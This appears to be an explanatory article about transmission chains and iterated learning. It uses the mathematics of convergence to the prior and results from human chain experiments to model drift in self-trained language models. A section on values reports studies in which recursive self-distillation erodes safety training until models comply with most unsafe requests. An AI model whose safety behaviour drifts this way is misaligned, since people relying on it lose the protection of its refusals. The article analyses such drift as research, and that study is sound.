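# Iterated learning and transmission chains as models of drift in self-trained AI

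## Transmission chains and how self-training resembles them

A transmission chain is a sequence of learners in which each one receives only what the previous one produced, as in the children's game of telephone. Iterated learning is the wider process: someone learns a behaviour from a person who learned it in the same way, and this repeats over generations. Languages, songs and stereotypes all spread like this, and psychologists and linguists have long studied how this repetition affects them. Developers now train some language models, the programs behind chatbots, on text that the same model, or an earlier version of it, wrote, a practice called self-training. Because of this, researchers since 2023 have applied the psychologists' and linguists' methods, and some of their mathematics, to language models.

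### Bartlett's drawings and Kirby's languages

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described the classic transmission chains in his book *Remembering* (1932). He showed a participant a picture or a story, took it away, and asked them to reproduce it from memory. The next participant studied that reproduction instead of the original, and so on. The material ranged from Native American folk tales to reports of sporting events. Details dropped out, but some changes followed a pattern. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) describes how drawings could move towards conventional ways of depicting a thing, because participants imposed their expectations on what they recalled. Bartlett concluded that remembering is a kind of reconstruction. A chain reveals shared expectations more clearly than one person's mistake does, because people who share an expectation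 keep making mistakes in the same direction.

In the late 1990s several researchers simulated the chain in software. Simon Kirby's *Learning, Bottlenecks and Infinity* put two simulated agents in each generation, a speaker and a hearer. The program picks 50 meanings at random from a stock of simple propositions such as loves(mary, john), and the speaker has to express each one as a string of letters. Where its grammar has no way to express something, the speaker invents one, and an agent with no grammar at all produces one to three random letters. The hearer tries to build a grammar from the pairs of meaning and string. Then the program deletes the speaker, makes the hearer the new speaker and adds a new hearer that knows nothing. Only utterances pass from one generation to the next, with no reward for communicating well and no natural selection.

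The hearer learns by comparing rules. If it hears "heatherlovesjohn" and "heatherlovespeter" along with their meanings, it replaces the two memorised sentences with one pattern, "heatherloves" plus a name, and a list of names. In Kirby's worked example, the learner could produce sixteen sentences after hearing four like these.

The early languages were little more than word lists. One early grammar had 43 rules, most of which paired a whole meaning with an arbitrary string such as "ttm" or "nx". By generation 5,000 the languages were compositional, which means the meaning of a sentence followed from the meanings of its parts. In one run with five predicates and five nouns, a single sentence rule and ten words covered all 100 possible meanings. Kirby got the same result with sets of 12 to 448 meanings.

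The limit of 50 utterances, which Kirby calls the bottleneck, explains why the language becomes regular. An arbitrary pairing survives only if the next hearer hears it, but a hearer can reconstruct a regular sentence from others that follow the same rule. Irregular material is therefore repeatedly lost, and once a hearer has generalised a regularity, the next generation hears more examples of it. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, adds that a tighter bottleneck makes structure appear faster, up to some limit. The design has been known as the iterated learning model since Kirby (2001), *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*.

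Kirby's hearer is a program for finding patterns of exactly this kind, so the chain may only have gradually reproduced what the programmer had put in. Kirby takes this objection seriously. Other researchers had obtained compositional languages from neural networks and from learners that simply store examples, which is evidence against the objection, but nobody could say precisely what biases a given neural network brought to the task.

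### Priors, and where a chain settles

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, avoided this problem by studying learners whose biases are explicit from the start. Their learners follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence.

Suppose someone looks out in the morning and sees a wet street. Only two explanations are in play, overnight rain and a street-cleaning lorry, and from long acquaintance with the street the person gives rain 80% and the lorry 20%. Those figures are the prior. The likelihood is how probable the observation would be if a given explanation were true. Rain and lorry both soak a street for certain, so the wet street favours neither, and the posterior, meaning the probabilities after the evidence, stays at 80 and 20. Then the person notices that the roofs of the parked cars are dry. The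 lorry always leaves them dry; after rain that happens perhaps one time in twenty. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for rain and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the lorry, which, scaled to add up to one, is about 17% and 83%. In symbols, with h for the hypothesis and d for the data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Inductive bias is the looser term for whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. When the wet street was the only evidence, bias alone made rain the better bet, and the prior expresses that bias as a number. Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading a prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. They also warn against equating it with anything inborn, because limited memory, experience from other domains and the biases of a general-purpose learning algorithm all contribute to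 it.

A row of such learners forms a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The tenth learner hears only the ninth, so what the first learner heard can affect the tenth only through traces that survive in the ninth learner's speech.

Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a learner who hears language A ends up speaking B 10% of the time, while a learner who hears B ends up speaking A 30% of the time. If thousands of these chains run side by side and nearly all start with B, more chains switch to A in each generation than switch back, and the share speaking A rises towards 75%. At 75%, the 10% of A-chains that switch to B balance the 30% of B-chains that switch to A, so the proportions stay constant. This is the stationary distribution. Individual chains keep switching languages,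 but the overall split stays at 75 to 25, and it would be the same if nearly all the chains had started with A. The distance from the stationary distribution shrinks by 40% per generation, so less than 1% of the original gap remains after ten generations.

A chain's starting point sometimes has a permanent effect. If learners copy both languages perfectly, every chain keeps its first learner's language forever. The more faithfully learners copy, the longer the original data influence the chain.

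### Self-training as a chain

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) explicitly compare language models to transmission chains in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. In their comparison, a model that trains on text is a learner, the text it then writes is the next learner's data, and the model's inductive biases play the role of the prior.

| Part of the chain | Kirby's simulation | Self-training |
|---|---|---|
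| Learner | A hearer with no grammar | A model at the start of a training round |
| Data received | Pairs of meanings and strings from the last speaker | Text that the last model wrote |
| Learning | Building a grammar | Adjusting the model's weights |
| Production | Putting new meanings into strings | Sampling new text from the model |
| Generation | One change of speaker | One round of training and writing |

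Guo and colleagues present this as a structural correspondence, but not as a mathematical equivalence. Training changes a network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce its error on the text. It is an open question when that procedure amounts to drawing a hypothesis from a Bayesian posterior. The amount of data also differs, since their experiments used 50,000 passages per generation and Kirby's used 50 utterances. Many self-training systems also discard poor samples before training on the rest, which Kirby's simulation did not do.

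### Three kinds of loop

Research on language models that consume their own output covers three set-ups, which differ in what can change from one generation to the next.

In a frozen loop, the model is not trained, so only the text changes. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran a version of Bartlett's experiment with instances of a language model in place of the participants. They gave the model a human-written text with an instruction to rephrase it, continue it or take inspiration from it. They then gave the result to a fresh instance of the same model with the same instruction, and repeated this for 50 generations.

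In a reset chain the model does train, but every generation starts from the same base model, so the previous generation affects the next only through the text it wrote. Guo and colleagues chose this design so that any decline had to come through the data, and because the theory assumes that all learners start out the same. Resetting is also used in practice to limit drift. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, trained Google's PaLM 2 models on their own correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and went back to the base model each round for this reason. Restarting gave similar scores on the task itself to continuing from the last round's weights, and much better scores on tasks outside the training. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports a smaller gap, with a model that started from an already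 fine-tuned checkpoint reaching on average 96% of the performance of one that started from the base.

In a carried-over chain, each generation starts with the weights the last one ended with. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) gave a Google model, Gemma 4 E2B, only topic names such as "Abstract Algebra". In each round, the model writes questions and answers, then drops questions whose answers it cannot reproduce on a fresh attempt or after a paraphrase, along with those it already answers correctly every time. It trains on the rest and starts the next round with its new weights. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose by 10.2 points. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) also carries weights over, using each round's updated model as both teacher and student in the next, but its teacher sees reference answers from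 outside the loop.

The classical results are about reset chains. Kirby's hearers start blank, Bartlett's participants had not seen the material before, and Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners share one prior. In a carried-over chain, each generation starts training with what the previous one learned already in its weights, so the prior that the theory treats as fixed may change along with the data.

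### Where the loop ends, and why values are at stake

If a loop of this kind keeps running, its output might stay close to the original data. The influence of those data might instead fade, and the output might settle into whatever the model already tended to produce. The output could also end up somewhere that neither the original data nor the model's biases would have suggested.

The answer matters a good deal if the loop carries a model's values. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, then use much less material to train it to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. Models now produce some of that later material. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to write training conversations, to write responses in line with its values, and to rank possible responses,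 all of which can go into training future versions. A process that forgets its starting point will lose the values if they belong to the data at the head of the chain, but it may preserve or even strengthen them if they have become part of the learner's bias.

Safety training can erode in a carried-over chain. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) took two models that refused or safely answered 20 harmful requests. They trained each model to match, without a cue, the output it gave with a harmless cue such as the word "Excellent", then made the updated model the next teacher. On a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B when the models trained on the teacher's answers. It rose only to between 47% and 57% when they trained on the student's.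 Randomly chosen benign prompts did not have this effect, but benign prompts selected to produce it did. The percentages come from the point in training where the safety scores were worst, so they show how far a chain can stray but not where it would settle.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found a decline in safety from training on more ordinary material. A coding model trained on problems and correct solutions from its own self-play gave safe responses 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a version that learned directly from the self-play through reinforcement learning. Both were less safe than the model they started from.

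There are four main accounts of where such chains end up. Griffiths and Kalish proved that learners who choose hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability end up at their prior, whatever the chain began with. Learners who lean towards the single most probable hypothesis end up at an exaggerated version of the prior, according to the analysis that Kirby and colleagues review. Models that train repeatedly on model output can lose variety and eventually quality, which is called model collapse. Research on model collapse attributes the drift to lost information, because a finite sample misses rare material and later generations cannot learn what they never see. In the fourth account, the outcome depends mostly on which outputs people or tests keep between generations and how much outside data is mixed in.

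## The view that chains converge on the learner's prior

The view that chains converge on the learner's prior has the simplest mathematics of the four accounts, and the other three are easiest to understand as departures from it. Griffiths and Kalish (2005) proved its central result in a few lines in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*. After enough generations of Bayesian learners, the probability of each language matches its prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. They found this surprising. It means that being regular or easy to pass on gives a language no long-run advantage unless the prior already favours such languages.

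The result holds for samplers. A sampler works out its posterior and then picks one hypothesis at random, giving each a chance equal to its posterior probability. In the example of the wet street and dry car roofs, a sampler would pick the lorry 83% of the time and rain 17% of the time. People often behave like this in experiments. If one of two lights comes on 70% of the time, many people guess that light on about 70% of trials, although they would be right more often if they guessed it every time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and Griffiths and Kalish cite it as a reason to take samplers seriously as a model of human learners.

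### The proof

Each generation consists of a speaker producing data and a learner choosing a language. A speaker of language j produces the data d with probability P(d | j), and a learner who receives d adopts language i with probability P(i | d). Many different data could lead from j to i, so the chance of that change is a sum over all of them:

P(j → i) = Σ_d P(i | d) × P(d | j)

Here Σ_d means "add up over every possible d". These are the transition probabilities of the chain. Now suppose that thousands of chains run side by side, and that in some generation the languages happen to be exactly as common as the prior makes them, so that a share P(j) of the chains speaks j. In the next generation, the share that speaks i is:

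Σ_j P(j → i) × P(j) = Σ_d P(i | d) × [ Σ_j P(d | j) × P(j) ]

The part in square brackets is how often the data d turn up across all the chains together, which is P(d). It is also the number that a learner divides by in Bayes' rule, so P(i | d) × P(d) equals P(d | i) × P(i), and the whole expression becomes:

Σ_d P(d | i) × P(i) = P(i) × Σ_d P(d | i) = P(i)

The last step works because the probabilities of everything a speaker of i might say add up to one. So the share speaking i is still P(i), and the prior is the stationary distribution.

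Less formally, the learners' prior now correctly describes the population they learn from. Individual learners still misidentify the previous speaker's language, but their mistakes in opposite directions cancel, which would not happen with any other mix of languages. Griffiths and Kalish also offer the intuition that the chain moves towards the prior because the first learner's data enter the chain only once, while every learner's inference brings in the prior again.

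A matching result holds for the data. Swapping the two steps in the proof shows that the data also have a stationary distribution:

P(d) = Σ_h P(d | h) × P(h)

This is the prior predictive distribution. One can sample from it by picking a language at random according to the prior and letting a speaker of that language talk. The output of a long chain therefore looks like that of a learner who had never heard anyone speak and guessed a language.

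The result for data also covers learners who never commit to one hypothesis. Such a learner averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and produces data from that average. Griffiths and Kalish point out that the data then change between generations with exactly the same probabilities as before. This makes the comparison with language models a little easier, since a language model outputs probabilities for the next word rather than a chosen hypothesis.

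"Convergence to the prior" means that, in the long run, each language appears as often as its prior probability implies. If the prior gives a language 1%, learners in about one chain in a hundred will be speaking it at any given moment, and in a single chain that runs for long enough, about one generation in a hundred will speak it. Chains therefore do not all settle on the language with the highest prior. A language that disappears from a chain can also return, because later learners still consider it possible, whereas learners who only copy the frequencies they hear cannot recover a lost language.

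### A sampling algorithm

Statisticians had used the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, since the 1980s for a different purpose. They often need random draws of two linked quantities and cannot draw the pair directly, but can draw either one once they know the other. Gibbs sampling starts with an arbitrary value for the second quantity, draws the first given the second, then draws a new second given the first, and so on. After enough rounds, the pairs have the right joint probabilities, whatever the starting value.

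In a transmission chain, the two quantities that Gibbs sampling alternates between are the hypothesis and the data. Each learner draws a hypothesis given the data, then speaks by drawing new data given that hypothesis. The target joint distribution is P(d | h) × P(h), in which each hypothesis has its prior probability. A chain of learners who sample this way is therefore a Gibbs sampler, with people or programs carrying out the steps.

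Griffiths and Kalish used this correspondence to apply results from statistics to how fast chains of learners converge. By standard measures, the distance between a Gibbs sampler's current distribution and its target shrinks geometrically, that is, by a roughly constant factor per round. The distance between a chain of learners and their prior shrinks in the same way.

### Two languages

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the theorem with two very small languages, L1 and L2. Each contains one word, "gavagai", which its speakers call out when they see certain objects, and the languages differ in which objects count. The numbers below assume that each learner hears one utterance, about an object on which the languages disagree, so the utterance fits only one of them. Speakers make a mistake 10% of the time, and the learners' prior is 0.6 for L1 and 0.4 for L2.

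If a learner hears an utterance that fits L1, the weights are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for L1 and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for L2, so the posterior for L1 is 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.931. If the utterance fits L2, the weights are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for L1 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for L2, so the posterior for L1 is 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.143.

A learner can get L1 from a speaker of L2 in two ways. Either the speaker makes a mistake and the learner follows it, or the speaker talks correctly and the learner picks L1 anyway:

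P(L2 → L1) = 0.1 × 0.931 + 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.222

The same reasoning in the other direction gives:

P(L1 → L2) = 0.9 × 0.069 + 0.1 × 0.857 = 0.148

The switches in the two directions balance when the share of speakers with L1 is 0.222 / (0.222 + 0.148) = 0.6, which is the prior. The share of utterances that fit L1 settles at 58%, slightly below the 60% of speakers with L1, because speakers sometimes make mistakes.

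How quickly the chain converges depends on the eigenvalues of its matrix of transition probabilities. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to the stationary distribution, which the chain leaves unchanged. The second largest in absolute value determines how slowly the influence of the starting language fades. With only two languages, it equals 1 minus the two switching probabilities, here 1 − 0.222 − 0.148 = 0.63, so 63% of the remaining distance from the prior survives each generation. If the first speaker uses L2, the chance of finding L1 after n generations is 0.6 × (1 − 0.63ⁿ). This is 0.22 after one generation, 0.54 after five and 0.59 after ten, by which point the starting language makes almost no difference.

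### More data, slower drift

The amount of data per generation appears nowhere in the proof, so it cannot affect where the chain ends up. It has a very large effect on the speed. A learner who hears more utterances is more likely to identify the previous speaker's language correctly, so switches become rarer. Here is the same example with more utterances per generation:

| Utterances per generation | Chance of L2 → L1 | Chance of L1 → L2 | Second eigenvalue | Generations until about 1% of the initial gap is left | Final share of L1 |
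|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.63 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.90 | 42 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.97 | 140 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 | 0.998 | 2,200 | 0.6 |

Even with ten utterances, which is very little data, the chain needs about 2,200 generations. Guo and colleagues passed on 50,000 passages per generation, and a real self-training run may last only a handful of rounds. If the theorem applies to such a run at all, it predicts hardly any movement in features for which the text gives strong evidence. Features with only weak evidence could drift towards the prior within a few rounds. A chain that looks stable after five generations may therefore be transmitting the features faithfully, or drifting too slowly for the change to show.

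Griffiths and Kalish checked the claim about speed and destination on a larger set of languages, with four meanings and four possible utterances. The set contained all 256 word lists that assign an utterance to each meaning, plus four compositional languages. In one set of simulations, the compositional languages shared half the prior's weight, so each was 64 times as probable as any one word list. Speakers made mistakes 5% of the time, and learners received one, three or ten examples.

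Over 10,000 generations, the languages appeared in proportion to their prior probabilities in all three cases, but the cases differed in how long each language lasted. With ten examples, one compositional language could dominate for hundreds of generations before another replaced it. Griffiths and Kalish then cut the prior weight of the compositional languages from 50% to 1%, which made each one slightly less probable than each word list, and compositional language no longer emerged.

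This undercuts Kirby's view that the bottleneck made his simulated languages regular. For samplers, a tight bottleneck makes the chain reach the prior sooner, and it can make languages that the prior favours more stable relative to others, but the prior must already favour regularity. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that iterated learning is only the mechanism, and that researchers should study the assumptions built into the learners. They suspect that the learning programs in the earlier simulations had an implicit prior favouring compositional languages. Kirby had raised the same objection to his own work.

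They are careful not to claim more than that. Most of those programs have no clean Bayesian interpretation. Researchers also often ended the simulations once the language stopped changing, but a chain that can reach every language should keep changing indefinitely. The theorem may therefore not cover Kirby's hearers.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that all the learners have the same prior, and it uses a single P(h) both for the population and for the learners' inferences. *When extremists win* (Navarro and colleagues, 2018) examines chains in which the learners' priors differ. In these chains, the learners with the most extreme biases often distort the outcome, which may match neither any individual learner nor the group's average.

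In the two-language example, suppose half of the learners have no preference between the languages, the other half give L1 a prior of 0.99, and their order in the chain is random. The average prior for L1 is 0.745, but the chain settles at about 0.85. This happens because learners without a preference pass on most of what they hear, including what the near-certain learners said, while the near-certain learners mostly ignore the evidence.

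Among language models, reset chains come close to meeting this assumption, while carried-over chains may not.

*The learners know how speakers produce data.* The proof needs the learner's P(d | h) to match the speaker's actual behaviour, because otherwise the terms do not cancel. Suppose half of the utterances that fit L2 never reach the learner, the speaker tries again whenever one is lost, and the learner does not know about the losses. The share of L1 then settles at 72% instead of 60%. If the learners knew about the losses and allowed for them, it would go back to 60%. Self-training systems that discard some of the model's output create a similar mismatch unless training corrects for it.

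Convergence to the prior also requires that the world supply the meanings speakers express, independently of which language they speak, as Griffiths and Kalish assume. If learners instead treat the frequency of different events as evidence about the language, the chain's end point depends on the world as well as on the prior.

*The learners sample from the posterior.* Maximisers, who always take the most probable hypothesis, can end up with an exaggerated version of the prior.

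*No data come in from outside.* If each generation also received a few real sentences, or learned from several teachers, the prior alone would no longer determine where the chain ends up.

*The chain can reach every hypothesis.* Hypotheses with a prior of zero can be ignored, because learners never adopt them. The more serious problem is a language that the chain can never leave, as happens when learners copy perfectly. In Griffiths and Kalish's two-language example, this happens only if the languages differ on every object and speakers never make mistakes, in which case the second eigenvalue is 1. Any overlap between the languages or any error restores convergence, though it may take a very long time.

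Griffiths and Kalish intend the Bayesian description as an account of the problem a learner solves. The theorem doesn't require learners to do Bayesian calculations consciously or to keep a list of hypotheses in their heads. If the real process comes close to the Bayesian solution, they expect the result to hold approximately. Experiments are needed to find out how close people come.

### Chains of people learning a function

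Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated learning*, chose a task for which psychologists already knew a good deal about people's biases. Participants saw a horizontal blue bar on a screen and moved a slider to set the height of a red bar. A hidden rule linked the blue bar's length to the correct height. Training covered 50 lengths, and after each response a yellow bar showed the correct height. In the test, participants responded to 50 lengths, half of them new, without feedback. Each participant's test responses were then used as the correct answers in training the next participant. Neither participant knew this.

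The 288 participants, all psychology students, formed 32 chains of nine people. Eight chains began with a rule in which longer blue bars went with taller red bars, and eight began with the reverse. Another eight began with a U-shaped rule, and the last eight with random pairings.

Earlier experiments had found that people expect the first kind of rule, a rising straight line. Their initial guesses tend to follow such a line, and they need the least training to learn one. If chains converge on the learners' biases, rising lines should appear whatever the first person saw. Rising lines appeared in 28 of the 32 chains, usually within a few generations. Eight of those 28 had started with a rising line, so the more informative count is 20 of the 24 that started with something else.

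Eleven chains also produced a falling line for at least one generation, including all eight that began with one. Three chains were still producing falling lines at the end. Two of these had started with falling lines and one with random pairings. A fourth chain had not settled on any pattern by then.

Kalish and colleagues list several ways the experiment could have failed: the responses might have become random, jumped unpredictably between rules, or settled on a compromise between the original rule and people's expectations. They also had independent evidence about the bias before they started, so they could not choose the prior afterwards to suit the result. Chains that begin with random dots and produce a straight line are hard to explain without some contribution from the learners.

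It is a much weaker test of the exact theorem, which gives probabilities, because nobody had measured the probabilities people assign to rising and falling lines. Kalish and colleagues interpret the three falling chains as a sign that falling lines have some weight in the prior, but they could have interpreted one such chain or six the same way. They acknowledge that confirming convergence and mapping the final distribution would take considerably more data. The results also don't rule out maximisers, since a chain that exaggerated people's preference for rising lines would still produce mostly rising lines.

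### Chains of people learning categories

A second group of experiments quantified the prior. In *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006) showed participants drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small. A "species" consisted of four of the eight possible amoebae, which allows 70 different species. Since the work of the psychologist Roger Shepard and colleagues in 1961, researchers have sorted these 70 categories into six types. In the easiest type to learn, a single feature determines membership, for example when all the members have black nuclei. In the hardest, Type VI, no two members share more than one feature.

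In the first experiment, a participant saw two members of a species and picked the full species from the 15 possibilities that contained both. The computer then drew two members from the chosen species and showed them on a later trial, so each person's choices formed a chain. Each participant completed six chains of ten rounds, one starting from each type. These trials were mixed with an equal number whose examples came from randomly selected species. A second experiment used three examples, which left five possible answers.

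The chains moved quickly towards species defined by a single feature, whichever type they started from. The table shows the prior that Griffiths and colleagues estimated from people's choices. The last column is the share for each type divided by the number of species in that type.

| Type | What defines the species | Number of species | Prior, two examples | Prior, three examples | Prior per species, two examples |
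|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | 6 | 68.7% | 65.1% | 11.5% |
| II | A combination of two features | 6 | 13.6% | 19.5% | 2.3% |
| III | One feature, with an exception | 24 | 4.8% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| IV | One feature, with an exception | 8 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.15% |
| V | One feature, with an exception | 24 | 7.9% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| VI | No two members share more than one feature | 2 | 3.9% | 4.4% | 2.0% |

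If people had picked at random among all 70 species, only about 9% of their choices would have been of Type I.

Griffiths and colleagues put these estimates into the Bayesian model and calculated how common each type should be in each round. The predictions correlated with the observed proportions at 0.997 in the first experiment and 0.992 in the second. When they separated the chains by starting type, the correlation was 0.990 in both experiments. The model also reproduced temporary changes, such as a rise and fall in Type V among chains that began with Type VI.

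These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers estimated the prior from the same choices that made up the chains, so the agreement about the end point partly results from the method. They did not fit the round-by-round changes directly, but anyone who answers consistently and only from the current examples will produce much the same changes. A single type also accounts for about two thirds of the prior, and such uneven numbers make a high correlation easy to get.

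Griffiths and colleagues also left out many participants. Their statistical procedure sorted people into those who answered at random and those who answered as the model predicts, and they analysed only the second group, which had 69 of the 117 people in the first experiment and 64 of the 73 in the second. The procedure had no category for people who consistently used a non-Bayesian strategy.

Still, the results could have contradicted parts of the theory. A single set of prior weights had to account for people's choices across many different pairs of examples, which it might have failed to do. Comparing the two experiments is also a fair test of the claim about the amount of data, which predicts that chains with a third example will move more slowly towards the same end point. They did move more slowly, and the priors estimated from the two experiments were similar, though not identical.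 However, the chains with three examples had not finished converging after ten rounds, with Type I still gaining, so the evidence for the difference in speed is stronger than the evidence for the shared end point.

Most of the estimated prior agrees with Shepard's independent ranking of how hard the types are to learn, but Type VI does not. According to the ranking, people should have avoided Type VI, yet each Type VI species came out almost as probable as a Type II species and several times as probable as any species of Types III to V. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that their display caused this. In the older studies people had to remember the examples, while here they could see the examples and all the possible answers at once, which may have made the symmetry of Type VI easier to notice.

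That explanation is plausible, and it would make chains harder to predict. If the way a task appears on the screen can change the prior, a prior measured in one task may not apply to another task that uses the same categories.

Each participant formed their own chains, so every learner in a chain had the same biases. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish published a fuller set of experiments in 2008, including chains that passed from one person to the next. The review *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* notes that this design depends on everyone sharing the same biases. A related difficulty is that the 2006 results were averaged over many people. If each person always chose their favourite answer, but favourites varied, the group could look like a population of samplers even though nobody was sampling.

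## The view that chains exaggerate the prior

The sampler theorem does not explain why a tighter bottleneck made languages regular in Kirby's simulations, because for samplers the bottleneck affects only how fast a chain drifts. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths (2006), in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, found that the bottleneck's effect depends on how learners choose a language after weighing the evidence. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths published a fuller version under the same title in 2007.

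Dowman and colleagues model learners as maximisers, which in the wet street example would pick the lorry every time instead of 83% of the time. They suggest that this might be the more rational policy, because it gives learners the best chance of acquiring the same language as the person they learned from.

In their model, a language puts each of four meanings into one of four classes, which could stand for different ways of forming a past tense. A language is completely regular if all the meanings share one class, and completely irregular if each has its own. The prior favours regularity only slightly, making each completely regular language 1.7 times as probable as each completely irregular one. Speakers use a wrong class 5% of the time. The table shows the long-run share of each type of language, summed over the individual languages of that type.

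| Type of language | Number of languages | Prior | Outcome with 10 examples | With 6 examples | With 3 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four meanings in one class | 4 | 2.3% | 58% | 70% | 84% |
| Three in one class, one in another | 48 | 21% | 36% | 27% | 16% |
| Two in one class, two in another | 36 | 15% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Two in one class, the others separate | 144 | 53% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
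| All four in different classes | 24 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0% |

Completely regular languages have 2% of the prior probability, but most chains end up at one of them, and their share grows as the bottleneck tightens. With a bottleneck of ten examples, each completely regular language is more than 4,000 times as probable as each completely irregular one. Some bias is still necessary, since a uniform prior produced no clear preference for any language. But Dowman and colleagues found that the strength of the bias often made no difference to the outcome, and that the order in which the prior ranked the languages mattered most.

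When some meanings came up more often than others in the model, irregular forms survived mainly for the frequent ones, as they do in real languages. The ten most common English verbs, for example, all have irregular past tenses.

If learners are maximisers, the end of a chain does not show how strong their bias is. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* therefore concludes that a feature shared by almost every language may come from a weak preference, and that the strength of the preference may be unrelated to how widespread the feature is.

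### Two languages again

The two-language example shows where the exaggeration comes from, and that it does not always happen. With the same numbers as before and one utterance per generation, the evidence outweighs the prior of 0.6 for L1, so a maximiser picks whichever language the utterance fits. The language then changes only when the speaker makes a mistake, which happens 10% of the time:

P(L2 → L1) = P(L1 → L2) = 0.1

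The chain settles at 50% L1. Samplers would have kept the 60% preference, and maximisers have erased it.

Two utterances can contradict each other. The evidence then cancels out, the prior breaks the tie, and every learner in that position picks L1. A speaker of L2 passes the language on only by getting both utterances right, which has a probability of 0.81. A speaker of L1 fails to pass it on only by getting both wrong, which has a probability of 0.01:

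P(L2 → L1) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

P(L1 → L2) = 0.01

The share of L1 is now 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 0.95. A prior of 0.51 would give the same share, because it breaks ties in the same direction.

| Utterances per generation | Maximisers, prior 0.51 | Maximisers, prior 0.6 | Maximisers, prior 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

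With a prior of 0.95, a single utterance in favour of L2 is too little to change the learner's mind, so everyone after the first speaker uses L1. This happens for any prior above 0.9.

The jumping between odd and even numbers of utterances is specific to this small example, where only an even number can produce a tie. Griffiths and Kalish analysed a more natural version, in which the single utterance sometimes concerns an object on which the languages agree. Such an utterance carries no information, so the maximiser chooses L1. If half of the utterances are like this, L1 settles at 92% for every prior between 0.5 and 0.9. A preference affects maximisers only when the data leave them undecided, and they then exaggerate it.

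### The link to expectation-maximisation

Chains of samplers correspond to Gibbs sampling. Griffiths and Kalish found that chains of maximisers correspond to a variant of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm.

Statisticians use EM when part of what they need is hidden. Suppose a map shows hundreds of points that came from a few clusters, and nobody knows where the centres are or which point belongs to which cluster. Knowing either the centres or the assignments would make it easy to find the other. EM starts from a guess at the centres and alternates between two steps. The expectation step calculates the probability that each point belongs to each cluster, and the maximisation step moves the centres to best fit those probabilities. The fit never gets worse from one round to the next. Stochastic EM replaces the probabilities with a single random draw of the assignments.

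In a transmission chain, the hypothesis plays the part of the centres and the data passed between generations play the part of the hidden assignments. The speaker draws data at random given a hypothesis, and the next learner picks the best hypothesis given those data:

h_new = the h that maximises P(d | h) × P(h), where d comes from P(d | h_old)

The chain has no counterpart to the points on the map, because nothing from outside enters it. With a prior included, EM looks for the hypothesis that best combines the prior with the observations. Without observations, only the prior is left, so EM moves toward the prior's highest point.

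This is a rough guide. Griffiths and Kalish conclude that the stationary distribution should be approximately centred on the prior's maximum and more spread out when learners switch hypotheses more often, but they note that no explicit results exist for a list of separate hypotheses. The approximation can be poor, as in the two-language example, where the chain with one utterance spends half its time on the less probable language.

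### Learners with wrong assumptions

Chains of samplers can also miss the prior. Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009), in *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, put several samplers in each generation and pooled their output, which the next learners treated as if it came from one speaker. Samplers in the same generation often choose different hypotheses, so the pool was a mixture that none of the learners' hypotheses described, and the chain no longer settled at the prior.

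In the two-language example, if two samplers per generation contribute one utterance each and the next two learners hear both, L1 settles at 64% instead of 60%. Kalish and colleagues extended the sampler theorem to populations, but Ferdinand and Zuidema point out that the extension requires learners whose hypotheses cover every possible mixture of speakers.

They also give an example in which a chain of maximisers does not reflect the prior at all. Three hypotheses have priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each mostly produces its own kind of datum. With one datum per generation, the chain spends a third of its time on each hypothesis in the long run. With two data per generation, the shares are 0.83, 0.15 and 0.03.

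Ferdinand and Zuidema doubt that human language learners meet the sampler theorem's conditions, and they warn against treating a chain's failure to converge to the learners' prior as evidence that the learners are maximisers.

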